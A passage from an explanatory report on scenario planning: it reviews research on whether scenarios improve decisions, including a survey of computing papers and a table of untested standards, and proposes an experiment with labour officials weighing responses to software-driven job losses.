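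Chermack and five co-authors, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, write of the method's "proven advantages". In 2014, Phadnis and his colleagues had called the evidence of an effect on managers' thinking almost nonexistent. Researchers have published more since then, but the experiments and cases described here still don't justify the word "proven".

### Fifty-nine papers on computing

Researchers who study new technology have quickly taken up scenarios. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched for papers published from January 2015 to January 2025 in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. From 555 records, they kept 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. An average of two a year were published from 2015 to 2020, compared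 with 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, and 20 of those were published in 2022 or later.

| Main aim of the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what users and others affected need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to a novel technology | 5 |

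None of these aims is to help someone choose between policies, which is what the ministry needs. The papers are more useful as examples of how to involve people outside the usual expert groups. People without professional expertise wrote or assessed the scenarios in 64% of the papers, but their influence was often limited. In 21 papers, participants only gave feedback or ranked options, and they controlled the process in just five.

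The review recorded who wrote the scenarios, who assessed them and in what form. It did not score each paper's rigour or collect results on whether anyone's judgement improved. In this literature, "evaluation" mostly means gathering people's reactions to a scenario. One participant in a study of AI harms asked why nobody had thought like this before. That reaction is encouraging for the designers, but an enthusiastic participant may still have missed the most important harm.

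The papers also used six names for the method, though over half called it "speculative design". The inconsistent names make it hard for one group to build on another's results. Barnett and colleagues searched a single library and left out short papers, so we can't tell from the review what researchers elsewhere have measured. None of the experiments described above used scenarios about AI, and their results may not apply to a subject many readers already have strong feelings about.

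### How much of the checklist has anyone tested?

Researchers could test one of the eight standards directly by comparing scenarios that meet it with similar scenarios that do not, then measuring how well people judge or choose. None of these experiments did that, though some come close. The psychological studies of stories are relevant to two of the standards, mainly because they show what can go wrong.

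| Standard | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | argument and practitioners' experience | whether people plan better when they reject implausible futures |
| Internal consistency | a check that found inconsistencies in published climate storylines | whether consistent scenarios lead to better choices |
| Causal depth | analysts who rated a break in relations as likelier when they read a cause for it | whether the explanation also helps people act |
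| Clear narrative | absorbed readers who moved towards a story's beliefs | whether they understood the decision any better |
| Distinct causes | Goodwin and colleagues' best and worst cases, compared with no scenarios | how scenarios with different causes would have done |
| Challenge to assumptions | players who imagined several futures and changed strategy | whether officials would do so outside a game |
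| Relevance to a decision | freight experts whose advice followed their scenario | whether the advice was better |
| Openness about method | argument and practitioners' experience | whether outsiders who see the method find important mistakes |

Clear narrative has many advocates. In *Anticipating futures*, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue that planners can't do without narrative, though they accept that it guarantees nothing. The twenty scholars, from fields ranging from the humanities to engineering, base their argument on two workshops and a wide reading of the literature. They may well be right, but they didn't test the claim.

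A standard can be sensible without experimental evidence. For example, a scenario that contradicts itself is clearly a poor basis for a budget. The case for giving scenarios distinct causes is less obvious, and the ministry spent months on this, whereas the default three scenarios would have taken an afternoon.

### A fair test of the default three

Researchers could test whether scenarios improve judgement by asking labour officials from several countries to advise an invented country on whether to choose retraining, wage insurance or waiting. One group would read three scenarios in which software removes 5%, 15% or 30% of office jobs. A second group would read three scenarios with the same losses but different causes, such as a hiring freeze after a court ruling, a financial crash and an outside firm that takes over the work. A third group would get the same facts and no scenarios. *Testing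 the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) used a similar approach for fisheries, giving people a decision tool with either scenarios or forecasts.

The same person should write both sets, at the same length and with the same amount of human detail. Otherwise the second set might win because it is more fun to read. For the same reason, both sets should have three scenarios, even though the ministry chose four.

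The researchers would then run each official's advice through a simulated labour market many times and measure its regret. Most of the simulated futures should match neither set of scenarios. Goodwin's scenarios could not help because they were unrelated to the outcome, but a set that described the outcome exactly would have an unfair advantage. Halfway through, officials could revise their advice after seeing new data, which would show whether they had understood what the data meant. Since any simulation includes its designers' assumptions, the researchers should also use real cases with the names removed, such as the decline of typing pools.

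The study would need about 175 people in each of its three groups, or 525 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Few ministries could spare that many officials, but civil service colleges in several countries might manage it together. A second round could ask officials to write their own scenarios instead of reading finished ones.

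If the default three scenarios did as well as the set with different causes, the ministry should use the default three next time and spend the months it saves on better data about clerks. If different causes helped only the officials who wrote the scenarios, the minister would have to attend the workshop, because reading the four scenarios afterwards would not be enough.
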